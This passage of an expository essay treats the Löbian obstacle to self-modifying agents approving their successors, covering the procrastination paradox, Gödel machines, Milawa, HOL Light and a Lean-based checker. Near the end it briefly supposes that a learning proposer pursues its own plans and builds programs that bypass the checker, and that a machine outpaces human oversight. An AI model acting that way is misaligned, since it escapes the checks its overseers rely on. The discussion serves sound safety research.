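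The contradiction depends on the theory's axioms identifying the theory that they trust. *Self-referential theories* (2020) summarises work by Lucas, Benacerraf, Reinhardt, Penrose, Putnam and others on idealised machines that know things. A truthful machine that is capable of arithmetic, logic and self-reflection can't know both that it is truthful and which program it is. Reinhardt conjectured, and Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is *some* program, provided it doesn't know which one. The machine's knowledge of its truthfulness takes the form of a schema, with one axiom per sentence, as with T.

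It is hard to see how an agent could use Carlson's result to approve a successor. To prove the code lemma, the parent reads the successor's checker and identifies the theory in which the checker verifies proofs. The parent would then have to recognise that theory as its own before it could apply its trust in its own reasoning, and Carlson's machine lacks that knowledge.

### The button

An agent with the self-trusting theory can go wrong without any obvious logical trick. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same program.

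The agent considers doing nothing and reasons about its next self, which will either press the button or do nothing. The next self will do nothing only if it has found an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. The agent concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. At the next step it reasons in the same way and waits again, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

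The agent goes wrong because its trust in its next self depends on that self's trust in the one after, and so on without end. Each part of the reasoning still seems sensible, since people often put off a task trusting themselves to do it later, and they are usually right.

To put this in the formal model, let there be a single observation ô and two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for doing nothing. The fallback is to press, so π_fb(ô) = 1. Let π be the agent's own policy, sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb). The values are

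- EU(ô, 1) = 1;
- EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô)).

Under the second equation, doing nothing is worth whatever the same agent achieves from the same position. The equation defines EU in terms of a policy that itself refers to EU, so the definition again needs the diagonal lemma to make sense. The four premises of the license then become very simple, because the successor is the agent itself and there is no error case.

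| Premise | With the button |
|---|---|
| Value equation | EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô)), true by definition |
| Fallback condition | EU(ô, 1) ≥ EU(ô, 1) |
| Code lemma | π(ô) = 1, or T proves EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ EU(ô, 1) |
| Reflection premise | If T proves that inequality, it is true |

If π(ô) = 1, then EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 1) = 1. If T proves EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ EU(ô, 1), then by reflection EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1. Either way EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, π_fb(ô)), which is the target theorem for doing nothing. A proposer can now offer action 0 with this proof at every step, and the checker will accept it. The checker therefore no longer protects the goal, although the agent would still press if a different proposer returned an error.

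If the agent always does nothing, then π(ô) = 0 and the equation for EU(ô, 0) becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which any value satisfies. The agent's goal sets the value to 0, because the button never gets pressed. With that value, the value equation, the fallback condition and the code lemma are all still true for an agent that waits forever, but the target theorem is false, so the false premise must be the reflection premise.

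### How ZFC gets the button pressed

If T is ZFC, the reflection premise isn't available, so the agent can't use this argument to justify doing nothing and takes its fallback action of pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest that the Löbian obstacle is what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC. The same inability that stops an agent from approving a safe copy of itself also stops it from leaving the button to that copy forever.

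We can see how exact this is by imagining a proposer that offers to do nothing whenever T has a proof that doing nothing is good enough, and returns an error otherwise. (This is an idealisation, because no program could finish searching for a proof that doesn't exist.) Let G be the target theorem for doing nothing, EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1). If T proves G, the agent waits forever, and G is false. If T doesn't prove G, the agent presses, and G is true, since an agent that waited one step would have pressed at the next. So

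G ↔ ¬□G.

G is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that ZFC can't prove G. If ZFC is sound, it can't prove G, so the agent presses and G is true. The agent could have waited a step without any loss, but it had no proof of that, and a proof of G would have made G false.

If T also includes the reflection schema, it proves □G → G. The equivalence gives ¬□G → G, and one of □G and ¬□G must hold, so T proves G. This is almost exactly the agent's informal reasoning: either my next self presses, or it has a proof that not pressing is fine, and in both cases things turn out well. But if T proves G, then it proves □G by necessitation, and therefore ¬G by the equivalence. The procrastinating agent's argument therefore proves that the self-trusting theory is inconsistent, without using Löb's theorem.

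### Does the paradox depend on infinite time?

Several people discussing *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post that transfers the paradox to agents that reason with probabilities, objected that a button an agent may press at any moment, forever, is an unusual thing to worry about. One commenter pointed out that the agent's argument has no base case. The agent shows that the button gets pressed if its successor's reasoning is right, and that its successor's reasoning is right if the next one's is, but it never shows that any of them presses. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown that has to reach zero, the button will get pressed. With a limit of three steps, doing nothing at the third step is worth 0, so an agent with a sound theory presses then at the latest, and its earlier selves were right to rely on it.

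Another participant found it hard to take the paradox seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such problems seem unlikely to arise. One reply was that a person sees immediately, even in the infinite case, that the way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal model of reasoning that does not reach this conclusion leaves out something people do, and we would like to know what that is before relying on the model elsewhere.

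Another remedy is to make the button lose value over time, say one per cent with each step. Waiting one step and then falling back is then worth 0.99, while pressing now is worth 1, so the fallback condition fails and the derivation no longer justifies waiting. The post mentions a more general version, suggested by Benja Fallenstein, which allows only goals on which sufficiently late actions have very little effect. Whether that is acceptable depends on the goal. In the discussion, a participant who leaned towards this restriction also asked whether a flourishing civilisation that eventually died out could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely, if it lasted long enough. Anyone who thinks it could not has a goal that the restriction excludes.

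Neither deadlines nor discounting can rescue the self-trusting theory, because the proof of 0 = 1 from its axioms doesn't involve time, buttons or utility. An agent with that theory and a deadline can still find a valid proof that missing the deadline is fine. Deadlines and discounting may help only when the theory is consistent. The button example is still useful because it also identifies theories that are consistent but unsafe.

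### A test with two sides

Such theories do exist. The self-trusting theory is meant to do in one step what a parent and its successors might do with a series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each proves the soundness of the next and none proves its own. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if an infinite series of this kind extends Peano arithmetic, every theory in it has only nonstandard models. These models satisfy the theory's axioms but contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. The ordinary numbers therefore don't satisfy the axioms of any theory in the series, so each theory proves something false about them.

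With the button, the false statement might be "at some step n, an agent presses". Each theory in the series could prove this without contradicting itself, because in its models the pressing happens at one of the extra numbers, which come after every step the agents will ever reach. The series that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built in 2013 has this defect. Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that its theories are consistent but unsound.

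A proposed workaround therefore has to meet two requirements. The agent must be able to keep licensing rewrites that are obviously safe, including a successor that has the same checker and only a better proposer. It must also press the button at some definite step when its only reason to wait is trust in its later selves. An agent using ZFC meets only the second requirement. An agent using the self-trusting theory licenses every safe rewrite and every unsafe one, and it can put off pressing the button forever. Fallenstein and Soares ask that a good solution to the obstacle avoid bringing back the paradox, so a proof of consistency isn't enough to recommend a workaround. We also have to check whether what the theory proves about successors is true.

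The workshop post describes the problem as avoiding both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It reports that some known constructions do this, but that the people who work on them want more, including an agent that can trust exactly itself without having to rewrite its program each time it examines its own code.

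## Does it help to keep the checker and change only the proposer?

The smallest useful rewrite keeps the checker's code unchanged and puts in a better proposer. It seems that an agent should be able to approve this, because the guarantee for the original agent holds for every proposer and the agent already relies on this checker for all its decisions.

Keeping the same checker helps with the code lemma, because the parent runs the same few lines itself. But it also keeps the same theory, and when T′ = T, Löb's theorem blocks the reflection premise. The difficulty is that a new proposer will offer proofs the parent hasn't seen. Locking the checker against rewrites wouldn't help, since the difficulty doesn't come from the checker's code.

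### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the costs and rewards, and the machine's utility function u, which could be the expected sum of its rewards for the rest of its life.

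The searcher looks for a switch program, which would carry out a rewrite, together with a proof of the target theorem

u(run the switch program now) > u(leave the software as it is).

When it finds both, the machine runs the switch program, which may replace everything, including the searcher and the checker.

A Gödel machine searches for proofs by running small programs that construct them. These programs can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which append an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they can't add an incorrect line. The small programs are the proposer and the fixed instructions are the checker, much as in LCF. The fallback is to leave the software unchanged. Because that software is itself a Gödel machine, Fallenstein and Soares describe the fallback as a rewrite into another proposer–checker agent, which has the same kind of fallback,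 and so on.

Schmidhuber expected that the machine would often keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs. This would improve its proposer and leave its checker unchanged. He thought it could be easy to prove that such a change was worthwhile. For example, making a subroutine of the searcher twice as fast would certainly be worth the negligible time needed to install the change, whatever the exact utilities.

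### Why the machine can't approve a slightly different searcher

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies to this machine too. Let G be the present machine and G′ the same machine with a slightly altered searcher. G has to prove that becoming G′ is at least as good as staying G. The code lemma is no harder to prove than before, but G also needs the reflection premise for a successor whose theory is the same as its own.

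The doubts about T don't cancel out, even though G and G′ use the same theory and are equally exposed to any fault in it, because the two searchers find different proofs. Suppose T contained a contradiction. The old searcher might only ever find harmless proofs, while the new one might find the contradiction early and use it to justify opening the reservoir gate fully. People who trust T regard this as too remote to matter. But G needs a proof that G′ won't do this, and such a proof generally has to rule out the contradiction.

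The claim that a faster subroutine is better also depends on T being sound. Suppose G′ finds the same proofs in the same order, only sooner. If T is sound, each rewrite that these proofs license is an improvement, and it's good to have it sooner. But suppose T had a fault, and the old searcher would need 150 years to reach the first proof that licenses a harmful rewrite. A machine that lasts 100 years would never reach that proof with the old searcher, but would reach it after 75 years with one that is twice as fast.

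### When waiting might turn out perfectly by luck

The reservoir agent could calculate in T the value of its fallback, which was to keep the gate shut. A Gödel machine's fallback is harder to evaluate because it depends on which proofs the unchanged machine will find later. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if T is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any policy, even the best one, because its searcher might happen to find a faulty proof for it. To prove that some action is strictly better than waiting, G would have to rule out this possibility, and it can't do so without proving that T is consistent.

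Suppose the gate can move only once, and a short wait does no harm. Opening it a quarter of the way is worth 0.7, the maximum, and opening it a tenth of the way is worth 0.6. If G waits, its later self might open the gate a quarter of the way, so waiting might also be worth 0.7. G therefore can't prove that opening the gate a quarter of the way now is strictly better than waiting.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. G can then open the gate a quarter of the way, because nothing its later self does could be worth more than 0.7. But it still can't open the gate a tenth of the way, even if its later self would never find anything better and would leave the gate shut, which is worth 0.5. With the relaxed theorem, G can act only if it can prove that the action is at least as good as the best result waiting might bring.

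Fallenstein and Soares conclude that G can't prove any action strictly better than its fallback. That goes slightly too far, because delay may lose reward that no later action can recover. If waiting loses 0.05, the most any later self can end up with is 0.65, and G can prove that 0.7 is more. One of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy target theorem works this way. A machine is in a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. It can prove that it should stop setting up and start pressing, because any delay loses reward that it can't make up later.

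### What Schmidhuber claimed

Schmidhuber asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes its first change only if it can prove the change useful, taking all later changes into account. His main theorem is that any rewrite the machine makes on the basis of a target theorem is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. The value of waiting already accounts for every alternative the searcher might find later, so a proof that making the rewrite is better than waiting covers them all.

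The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but strictly it needs them to be sound, because a consistent theory can prove a false inequality. Either way, Schmidhuber makes the assumption from outside the machine's formal system, and the machine can't use it in its own proofs.

So Schmidhuber's theorem and the objection are compatible. The theorem concerns rewrites for which the machine has proved the target theorem, and the objection is that it usually won't be able to prove one for a better searcher. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine has to ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove. He didn't find this worrying, because humans can't do much without a proof either. But humans can do something about the faster searcher, because the machine's designers believe that T's theorems are true and can conclude from this that the change is an improvement. The disagreement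 is over how much the machine loses. Schmidhuber's illustration of an unprovable target theorem involves pathological environments and utility functions, whereas a faster searcher is among the first things he expected the machine to look for.

Schmidhuber (2009) still required the machine to prove a rewrite useful before making it, but claimed that such machines can modify themselves without essential limits except those of computability. Both papers predate Fallenstein and Soares's argument, so neither is a reply to it.

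### Which rewrites pass

A rewrite can pass if the argument for it doesn't depend on whether T's proofs are true. The clearest case is a successor that T proves will behave exactly as the present machine would, perhaps because the rewrite only tidies the code. The new searcher finds whatever the old one would have found, at the same moment, so the two utilities are equal even if T is inconsistent, and the relaxed target theorem holds. The strict one also holds if the tidier code saves something the utility function counts, such as electricity, and changes nothing else.

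A rewrite that provably changes no behaviour helps little, because an improved proposer must at some point propose something the old one wouldn't have.

A rewrite can run into the difficulty even if it leaves the searcher unchanged. Schmidhuber imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that it ought to leave now and work out the details later. However, the agent will see different things in the shop than it would at home, and its searcher may use what it sees and so find different proofs. To compare going out with staying home rigorously, the agent has to assume that no proof found in the shop will lead to disaster.

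The machine may also add theorems it has already derived to its axioms, which can shorten later proofs. The enlarged set of axioms proves exactly what the old one did, so the machine gains no new reason to trust itself and can't acquire the reflection schema this way.

A successor that has no checker and has stopped looking for improvements is easier to approve than one that looks for them slightly faster. Schmidhuber noted that in the world with the lever, the machine may delete its proof searcher and just press the lever. T can prove what a lever-pressing program will do, and the program never acts on a proof, so the machine doesn't need to trust the program's proofs.

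Some recent systems named after the Gödel machine don't require a proof. According to The Decoder, the Huxley-Gödel Machine rewrites the code around a language model, runs experiments and keeps the variants that succeed. Experiments can provide evidence about a successor without any assumption about T, but they don't guarantee what it will do in situations they didn't test.

### Continue, quit or explode

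A small model shows exactly how a change in the proposer alone can destroy trust. Agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on act one after another, and all of them accept proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). Each agent has three options:

- quit, which is worth 0;
- explode, which is worth −10;
- continue, which gives agent n a reward of 1/2ⁿ plus whatever the next agent's choice is worth.

If they all continue, A₁ gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to 1, so they should all continue. (We have to stipulate that an endless run is worth this sum. As with the button, the rule that each value is a reward plus the next value doesn't settle it.)

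Each agent has a list of action-number pairs. It goes down the list and takes the first action that PA proves is worth at least the number paired with it. This is the same idealisation as in the button example. The list acts as the proposer, and PA is the checker's theory, which never changes.

Suppose that agent n's first entry is "continue, at least 1/2ⁿ". Let C be the sentence "every agent continues".

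1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. Then PA also proves that continuing is worth 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + … to agent n. That is twice 1/2ⁿ, so it is more than the entry requires.
3. So each agent finds a proof for its first entry and continues, which means that C is true.
4. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct, and every agent continues. Löb's theorem blocks the general license, but here it supplies the proof. The proof needs only one instance of the reflection schema, □C → C, which PA can derive because it can prove what is at the top of every agent's list.

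Now let A₁'s list have two entries, "continue, at least 1/2" and then "quit, at least 0". We change A₂'s list and leave the lists of the agents from A₃ onwards as they are.

| A₂'s list | What A₂ does | Best lower bound PA proves for A₁ continuing | What A₁ does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, at least 1/4 | Continues | 1 | Continues |
| Quit, at least 1/4; continue, at least 1/4 | Continues | 1/2 | Continues |
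| Explode, at least 1/4; continue, at least 1/4 | Continues | −9.5 | Quits |

A₂ behaves the same way in all three rows. With the last list, A₂ would explode only if PA proved that −10 is at least 1/4, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. So A₂ skips that entry and continues. But PA can't prove that A₂ won't explode, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So PA can't rule out that A₁ would get 1/2 − 10 = −9.5 by continuing. A₁ quits and gets 0, although continuing would have given it 1.

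The extra entry in the second row does less damage, because if PA were inconsistent, A₂ would merely quit. A₁ would still have its own reward of 1/2, which is exactly what its first entry requires. If A₁ had required 3/4 instead, it would have found no proof and quit in this case too, whereas with A₂'s original list it would still have continued.

A₁ can therefore rely on A₂ only if it knows in advance that no "explode" entry comes before the right "continue" entry. A parent that installs a cleverer proposer usually can't know this, and a proposer that searches widely may well consider a disastrous action before it finds a good one.

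## How much of a new checker's soundness can be proved in practice?

A successor may have a new checker as well as a new proposer. The reservoir agent, for example, might want a checker that accepts ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.7 as a single step, where the old one requires a long derivation from the axioms. People who write theorem provers, which are programs for constructing and checking formal proofs, also want such checkers and have proved a good deal about them. How much they can prove depends on which of three claims they are making. Let T be the old checker's theory and T′ the new checker's.

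- The code claim: if the new checker accepts p as a proof of φ, then p is a valid proof of φ in T′.
- The fidelity claim: if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then there is also a proof of φ that the old checker would accept. In other words, the new checker proves nothing new.
- The truth claim: if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ is true. In other words, the new checker proves only truths.

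The parent's code lemma depends on the code claim, and its reflection premise is the truth claim for the sentences φ(o′, a′).

### Which claims Löb's theorem blocks

T can prove the code claim by ordinary program verification, as with the code lemma. The fidelity claim relates two kinds of provability. If the new checker is an exact copy of the old one, the claim is trivial. If the new checker adds shortcuts, T has to prove that each shortcut can be expanded into steps that the old checker accepts. Neither proof requires T to infer that a sentence is true because it has a proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving both claims.

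The truth claim does allow that inference. Suppose T′ is at least as strong as T and T can prove this, so T proves □_T φ → □_T′ φ for every φ. Suppose the new checker also accepts every valid proof in T′. If T proved the truth claim, it would prove □_T′ φ → φ, and therefore □_T φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

People who believe that T is sound can infer the truth claim from the fidelity claim, because a proof of φ in T exists and they trust it. The agent can't, because the fidelity claim only lets it infer □_T φ from □_T′ φ, and it still needs the reflection schema for T to infer φ.

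### Milawa's eleven levels

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own checker ten times. Its logic deals with whole numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and includes induction. The original checker, Level 1, accepts only primitive steps. Davis kept it simple enough for people to review and wrote it as a function in Milawa's own logic. The same definition can run as a program and appear in theorems, so the statement that a Level 1 proof of φ exists can be expressed in the logic.

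Level 2 adds steps such as the one from A ∨ B ("A or B") to B ∨ A. At Level 1, this takes two further lines:

1. A ∨ B, which already has a proof.
2. ¬A ∨ A, which one of the primitive rules supplies.
3. B ∨ A, from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule. This rule infers B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, and here C is A.

Davis wrote a function that turns any proof of A ∨ B into a longer proof of B ∨ A. He then proved that if Level 1 accepts the original proof, it also accepts the longer one. After he had done the same for every new kind of step, a simple induction showed that any formula Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof. The function doesn't have to run when somebody uses Level 2, as long as it exists and has been proved to work.

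The full theorem prover was so complicated that verifying it in one step would have required a Level 1 proof far too large for Davis's computers. He therefore built intermediate checkers, each of which checked the proofs about the next. The table gives the number of theorems each new level required and the combined size of their proofs, measured by the number of ordered pairs they contain.

| Level | New steps it accepts | Theorems | Size (billions of pairs) |
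|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rules for "or" and "not" | 4,188 | 18.4 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and "if … then … else" | 815 | 8.0 |
| 4 | Supporting rules for simplifying goals and splitting them into cases | 991 | 19.1 |
| 5 | Chains of equalities | 1,071 | 9.3 |
| 6 | The main algorithm for splitting a goal into cases | 402 | 3.3 |
| 7 | The complete splitting routine, including clean-up | 749 | 0.9 |
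| 8 | A recorded run of the rewriter, which replaces terms with equal ones | 1,059 | 6.8 |
| 9 | Rewriting with rules that have no conditions | 2,475 | 1.5 |
| 10 | Rewriting with rules that have conditions | 616 | 60.6 |
| 11 | A whole proof plan that combines all these methods | 1,169 | 2.7 |

The row for Level 2 includes groundwork about lists, formulas and proofs. Each row leads up to the fidelity claim for that level, which says that whatever the level accepts has a Level 1 proof. Level 10 checked the proof of this claim for Level 11. Since Level 10 is faithful to Level 1, the claim also has a Level 1 proof, although nobody could write it out. Anyone who trusts Level 1 therefore has reason to trust Level 11.

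For one theorem, the Level 1 proof contains 3.7 billion pairs and takes more than three hours to check, while the Level 11 proof contains 800,000 and takes 13 seconds. The main programming and proving took Davis about two and a half years.

### Why Milawa can switch checkers

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen 2015) describes a working program that can replace its own checker. Milawa's command for doing this installs a new checker only if the current one has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim. Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the command never requires the truth claim. People have to argue for that claim themselves, and Davis gives an ordinary mathematical argument that the logic's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth.

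Davis's original plan for using a new checker, described in the dissertation proposal *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover* (2007), also included a rule of inference that allows the system to conclude φ once it has proved that φ is provable. If Level 2 accepts p as a proof of φ, the system can establish this by computation, derive from the fidelity claim that φ is provable, and use the rule to conclude φ. Unlike the axiom □φ → φ, the rule applies only after the system has proved □φ, and a parent considering a successor has no such proof yet.

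The fidelity claim has another limit. If T contains a hidden contradiction, every sentence has a proof in T, so every new checker satisfies the claim, however bad it is. A new checker could also make the contradiction easier to reach. When Davis tried to build a Level 1 proof of one theorem, the computer ran out of memory after more than 25 billion pairs, whereas the Level 11 proof needed only 27 million. Similarly, 0 = 1 might have a proof short enough to construct at Level 11 even if its shortest Level 1 proof were too long for anyone to construct. So a faster checker raises the same worry as a faster searcher in a Gödel machine.

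### Does the program do what its definition says?

The code claim can fail in practice. Milawa is a simplified version of ACL2, an established theorem prover. Davis lists reasoning errors that ACL2's developers fixed in 17 releases between 1998 and 2009. He planned Milawa's proofs in ACL2, but Milawa's checkers rechecked them all, so nobody has to trust ACL2.

Milawa's fidelity claims are about functions defined in its logic, but a computer runs Lisp programs, so the claims are useful only if the two agree. Whenever a user defines an ordinary function, the system creates the logical definition and the program together. Davis also checked the proofs on four computers with various Lisp systems, assuming they were unlikely to share an error. The complete runs took between 19 hours and 13 days. Several systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

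Davis and Myreen went much further, using HOL4, a theorem prover with a different logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of its core program follow that logic, and that Jitawa, the program that runs those lines, executes them correctly. Jitawa is 8,200 lines of verified machine code. The three results combine into a single theorem that Milawa, running on Jitawa, proves only statements that are true under its logic's semantics. The theorem holds no matter how often Milawa replaces its checker.

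This is the truth claim, and people have proved it for Milawa, a real program that can modify its own checker. They proved it in HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the proof. Anyone who relies on this proof has to trust HOL4, the mathematical model of the processor, 200 lines of unverified code that start Jitawa, and the physical machine.

### Changing the axioms on one side

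Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, shows how small the difference between the two theories can be. HOL Light is a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), in which one can reason about functions, functions of functions and so on. Only about 400 lines of code in it can create theorems. Harrison wanted to verify these lines in HOL Light itself. He couldn't hope to prove HOL's consistency in HOL, so he proved two neighbouring results:

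- HOL with an additional axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

In both cases he first proved that every theorem is true in a suitable universe of sets, and then derived consistency from that.

The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects, or "individuals". Without it, we can suppose that there is only one individual, along with the two truth values. There are then 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 2⁴ = 16 functions from those functions to truth values, and so on. Each collection is finite, so they all fit inside one infinite set, and HOL can prove that such a set exists.

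With infinitely many individuals, each step up the hierarchy gives a larger infinity than the last. HOL can't prove that any single set is large enough to hold the whole hierarchy. Axiom I states that there is one, which is a fairly modest assumption because ordinary set theory proves it. The two proofs differ mainly in which universe they use.

Harrison argues that verifying a logic slightly different from the one people use is still useful, because nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function may take a truth value called x and always return some fixed object, also called x, whose type is still open. If that type is then set to truth values, a faulty program confuses the two x's, and the function returns its argument instead of ignoring it. Harrison's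 proof covers the code that prevents this.

HOL Light could also have accepted the proof only because of a bug. Harrison thinks a bug nobody had seen elsewhere is unlikely to show up in just this proof, and other software can export the proof to a prover with a different internal design.

His model of the code was detailed, but it left out the rules for introducing new definitions and simplified some features of the programming language, OCaml. It also didn't cover a known weakness. OCaml programs can alter strings of text after creating them, which leaves HOL Light's protected data open to tampering.

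Later work filled some of these gaps. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended the proof to the rules for definitions and showed that a version of the core program written in CakeML, a language designed for verification, follows the rules of the logic. Kumar (2016) describes a verified compiler for CakeML and a core program for HOL designed to run in CakeML's verified environment. These results greatly strengthen the code claim. A proof of the truth claim for full HOL still has to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists, which HOL can't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) made an even stronger assumption to derive the truth of a statement in HOL from its provability in a copy of HOL. Their assumption is equivalent to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal (an infinity too large for ZFC to prove that it exists).

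Neither of Harrison's results justifies an agent in building a copy of itself. If the parent uses HOL and the successor uses HOL without infinity, the successor can't prove that there are infinitely many of anything. If the parent uses HOL with I and the successor uses HOL, the parent can approve the successor, but the successor can't approve another agent like itself in the same way.

### One outer checker that stays the same

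Another design keeps a strong checker fixed and lets the theories beneath it grow. Amin's *climber* (2026) is a small example written in Lean, a theorem prover and programming language. It applies LCF's division of labour to theories instead of theorems. A language model proposes a new axiom schema with a certificate, a Lean proof that every instance of the schema is true. If Lean accepts the certificate, the schema becomes part of the object theory, the theory being extended. Otherwise, the model receives Lean's error message and may try once more.

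The object theory starts out as T₀, a weak theory whose formulas are built from basic sentences and ⊥ (a sentence that is always false) using "if … then". T₀ can't derive Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, although the law is true whether p and q are true or false. We can show this by giving each formula the value 0, ½ or 1, where x → y has the value 1 if x is at most y, and otherwise the value of y. Everything T₀ derives then has the value 1. But if p is ½ and q is 0, then p → q is 0, (p → q) → p is 1, and Peirce's law has the value ½. The law's truth is easy to prove in Lean, so Lean admits it, and the extended theory can derive it.

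In a typical run, Lean admits Peirce's law, the rule that a sentence is true if its double negation is, and the rule that a sentence is true if it follows from its own negation. Given T₀, any one of these implies the other two, so only the first one admitted makes the theory stronger. The check ensures that the new axioms are true, but their usefulness depends on the proposer.

Amin also extended T₀ with its own reflection schema. The formulas include a symbol, prov, and Lean interprets prov φ as "T₀ derives φ". Lean can prove that T₀ is sound, so it admits the schema prov φ → φ. One instance, prov ⊥ → ⊥, states that T₀ is consistent, so the extended theory, T₁, proves T₀'s consistency, which T₀ can't do.

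T₀ can't prove prov ⊥ → ⊥ because it has no rules about prov. Its rules allow prov ⊥ to have any value, and if we give it the value 1, then prov ⊥ → ⊥ has the value 0. The result resembles Gödel's second incompleteness theorem but doesn't depend on it. T₀ can't do arithmetic or describe its own proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. The example therefore shows that the arrangement works, but doesn't test it against the Löbian obstacle.

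Amin describes the program as a propositional skeleton with one rung. In T₁, prov still refers to derivations in T₀, so T₁ doesn't prove its own consistency. A second rung would need a symbol for provability in T₁, and each later rung would need one for the theory below it. Amin expects each rung's soundness to follow from a theorem that Lean has already checked, which states that every theory built this way proves only truths, whatever the language model proposes.

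Adding more rungs will never make the object theory as strong as Lean. Lean proves that each theory it admits is consistent. If one of these theories could prove everything Lean proves, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. People must still take Lean's own soundness on trust. Work by Werner and Carneiro implies that Lean's logic is consistent if one accepts ZFC and infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. People must also trust the program that implements Lean, and check that Amin's definition of truth for the object theory is the intended one.

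### Is a fixed top level enough?

The upper limit is high, since Lean can express most ordinary mathematics and the reservoir agent needs little more than fractions. Milawa became much faster without proving any theorem that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle. A system whose method of improvement stays fixed might still become very capable, and it may be easier to prove things about than one that can rewrite every part of itself. If the limit became a problem, people could add an axiom from outside, as Harrison did with I.

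One reply is that people can fix the top level of a system only if they understand the system. If the proposer is a powerful learning program whose workings are obscure, parts of it may pursue their own plans and find ways to build other programs without submitting them to the checker. Arguments about how the program will behave once it has finished learning don't settle this, because a system that learns anything interesting may take too long to finish.

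People also disagree about whether outside help will be available when it's needed. A machine that is very good at mathematics and programming might redesign itself faster than people can follow, and it might be worse at making its successors trustworthy than at making them powerful. Others reply that a machine that can tell which designs would work ought to understand its own design, since all of them rest on similar ideas, and that its builders could explain the rest. This reply holds only if the builders got the first machine's goals right and know that they did.

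A fixed top level seems to be enough for a theorem prover, which only has to accept or reject proofs. An agent also has to choose actions, and the fixed checker avoids the obstacle only for changes that the designers have exempted from the usual requirement. Amin's program requires a proof that new axioms are true, but not a proof that the system will do at least as well after the change as its fallback would.

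Suppose the reservoir agent considers installing a separate controller at a downstream dam, with its own proposer and the same outer checker. The general argument for licensing it requires the truth claim for the outer checker's theory, which is also the agent's own theory. The designers could exempt such controllers too, but a rule that only required the right checker would also permit a controller whose fallback is to open the gate fully and flood the valley.

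## Can a series of different theories let each checker approve the next?

Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving the reflection premise when the successor's theory is its own or a stronger one. It doesn't stop the agent from proving the premise for a weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a series of theories based on this, and Fallenstein and Soares describe it for their own agents. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory Tₙ₊₁ consists of Tₙ and, for every formula φ, the axiom

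for every k: □_Tₙ φ(k) → φ(k).

T₁ proves that ZFC's theorems are true, T₂ proves this of T₁'s theorems, and so on. Suppose the reservoir agent uses T₇ and wants to install a successor that uses T₆. The reflection premise is now an axiom of T₇, so the agent can complete the derivation. The successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. An agent that uses T₀, which is ZFC, meets the Löbian obstacle.

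The series therefore allows seven rewrites. But an agent that leaves its code alone is its own successor, and a checker that uses T₇ can't approve a successor that also uses T₇. So the agent has to move down one theory at every decision, even if it changes nothing else. A reservoir agent that decides once an hour would reach T₀ in seven hours.

The theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, because there is then a set M that satisfies all of ZFC's axioms and whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones. Whatever ZFC proves is true in M, so the axioms that T₁ adds are also true in M. Whatever T₁ proves is therefore true in M, which makes T₂'s axioms true there, and the same step works for every later theory.

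### Starting from an infinite number

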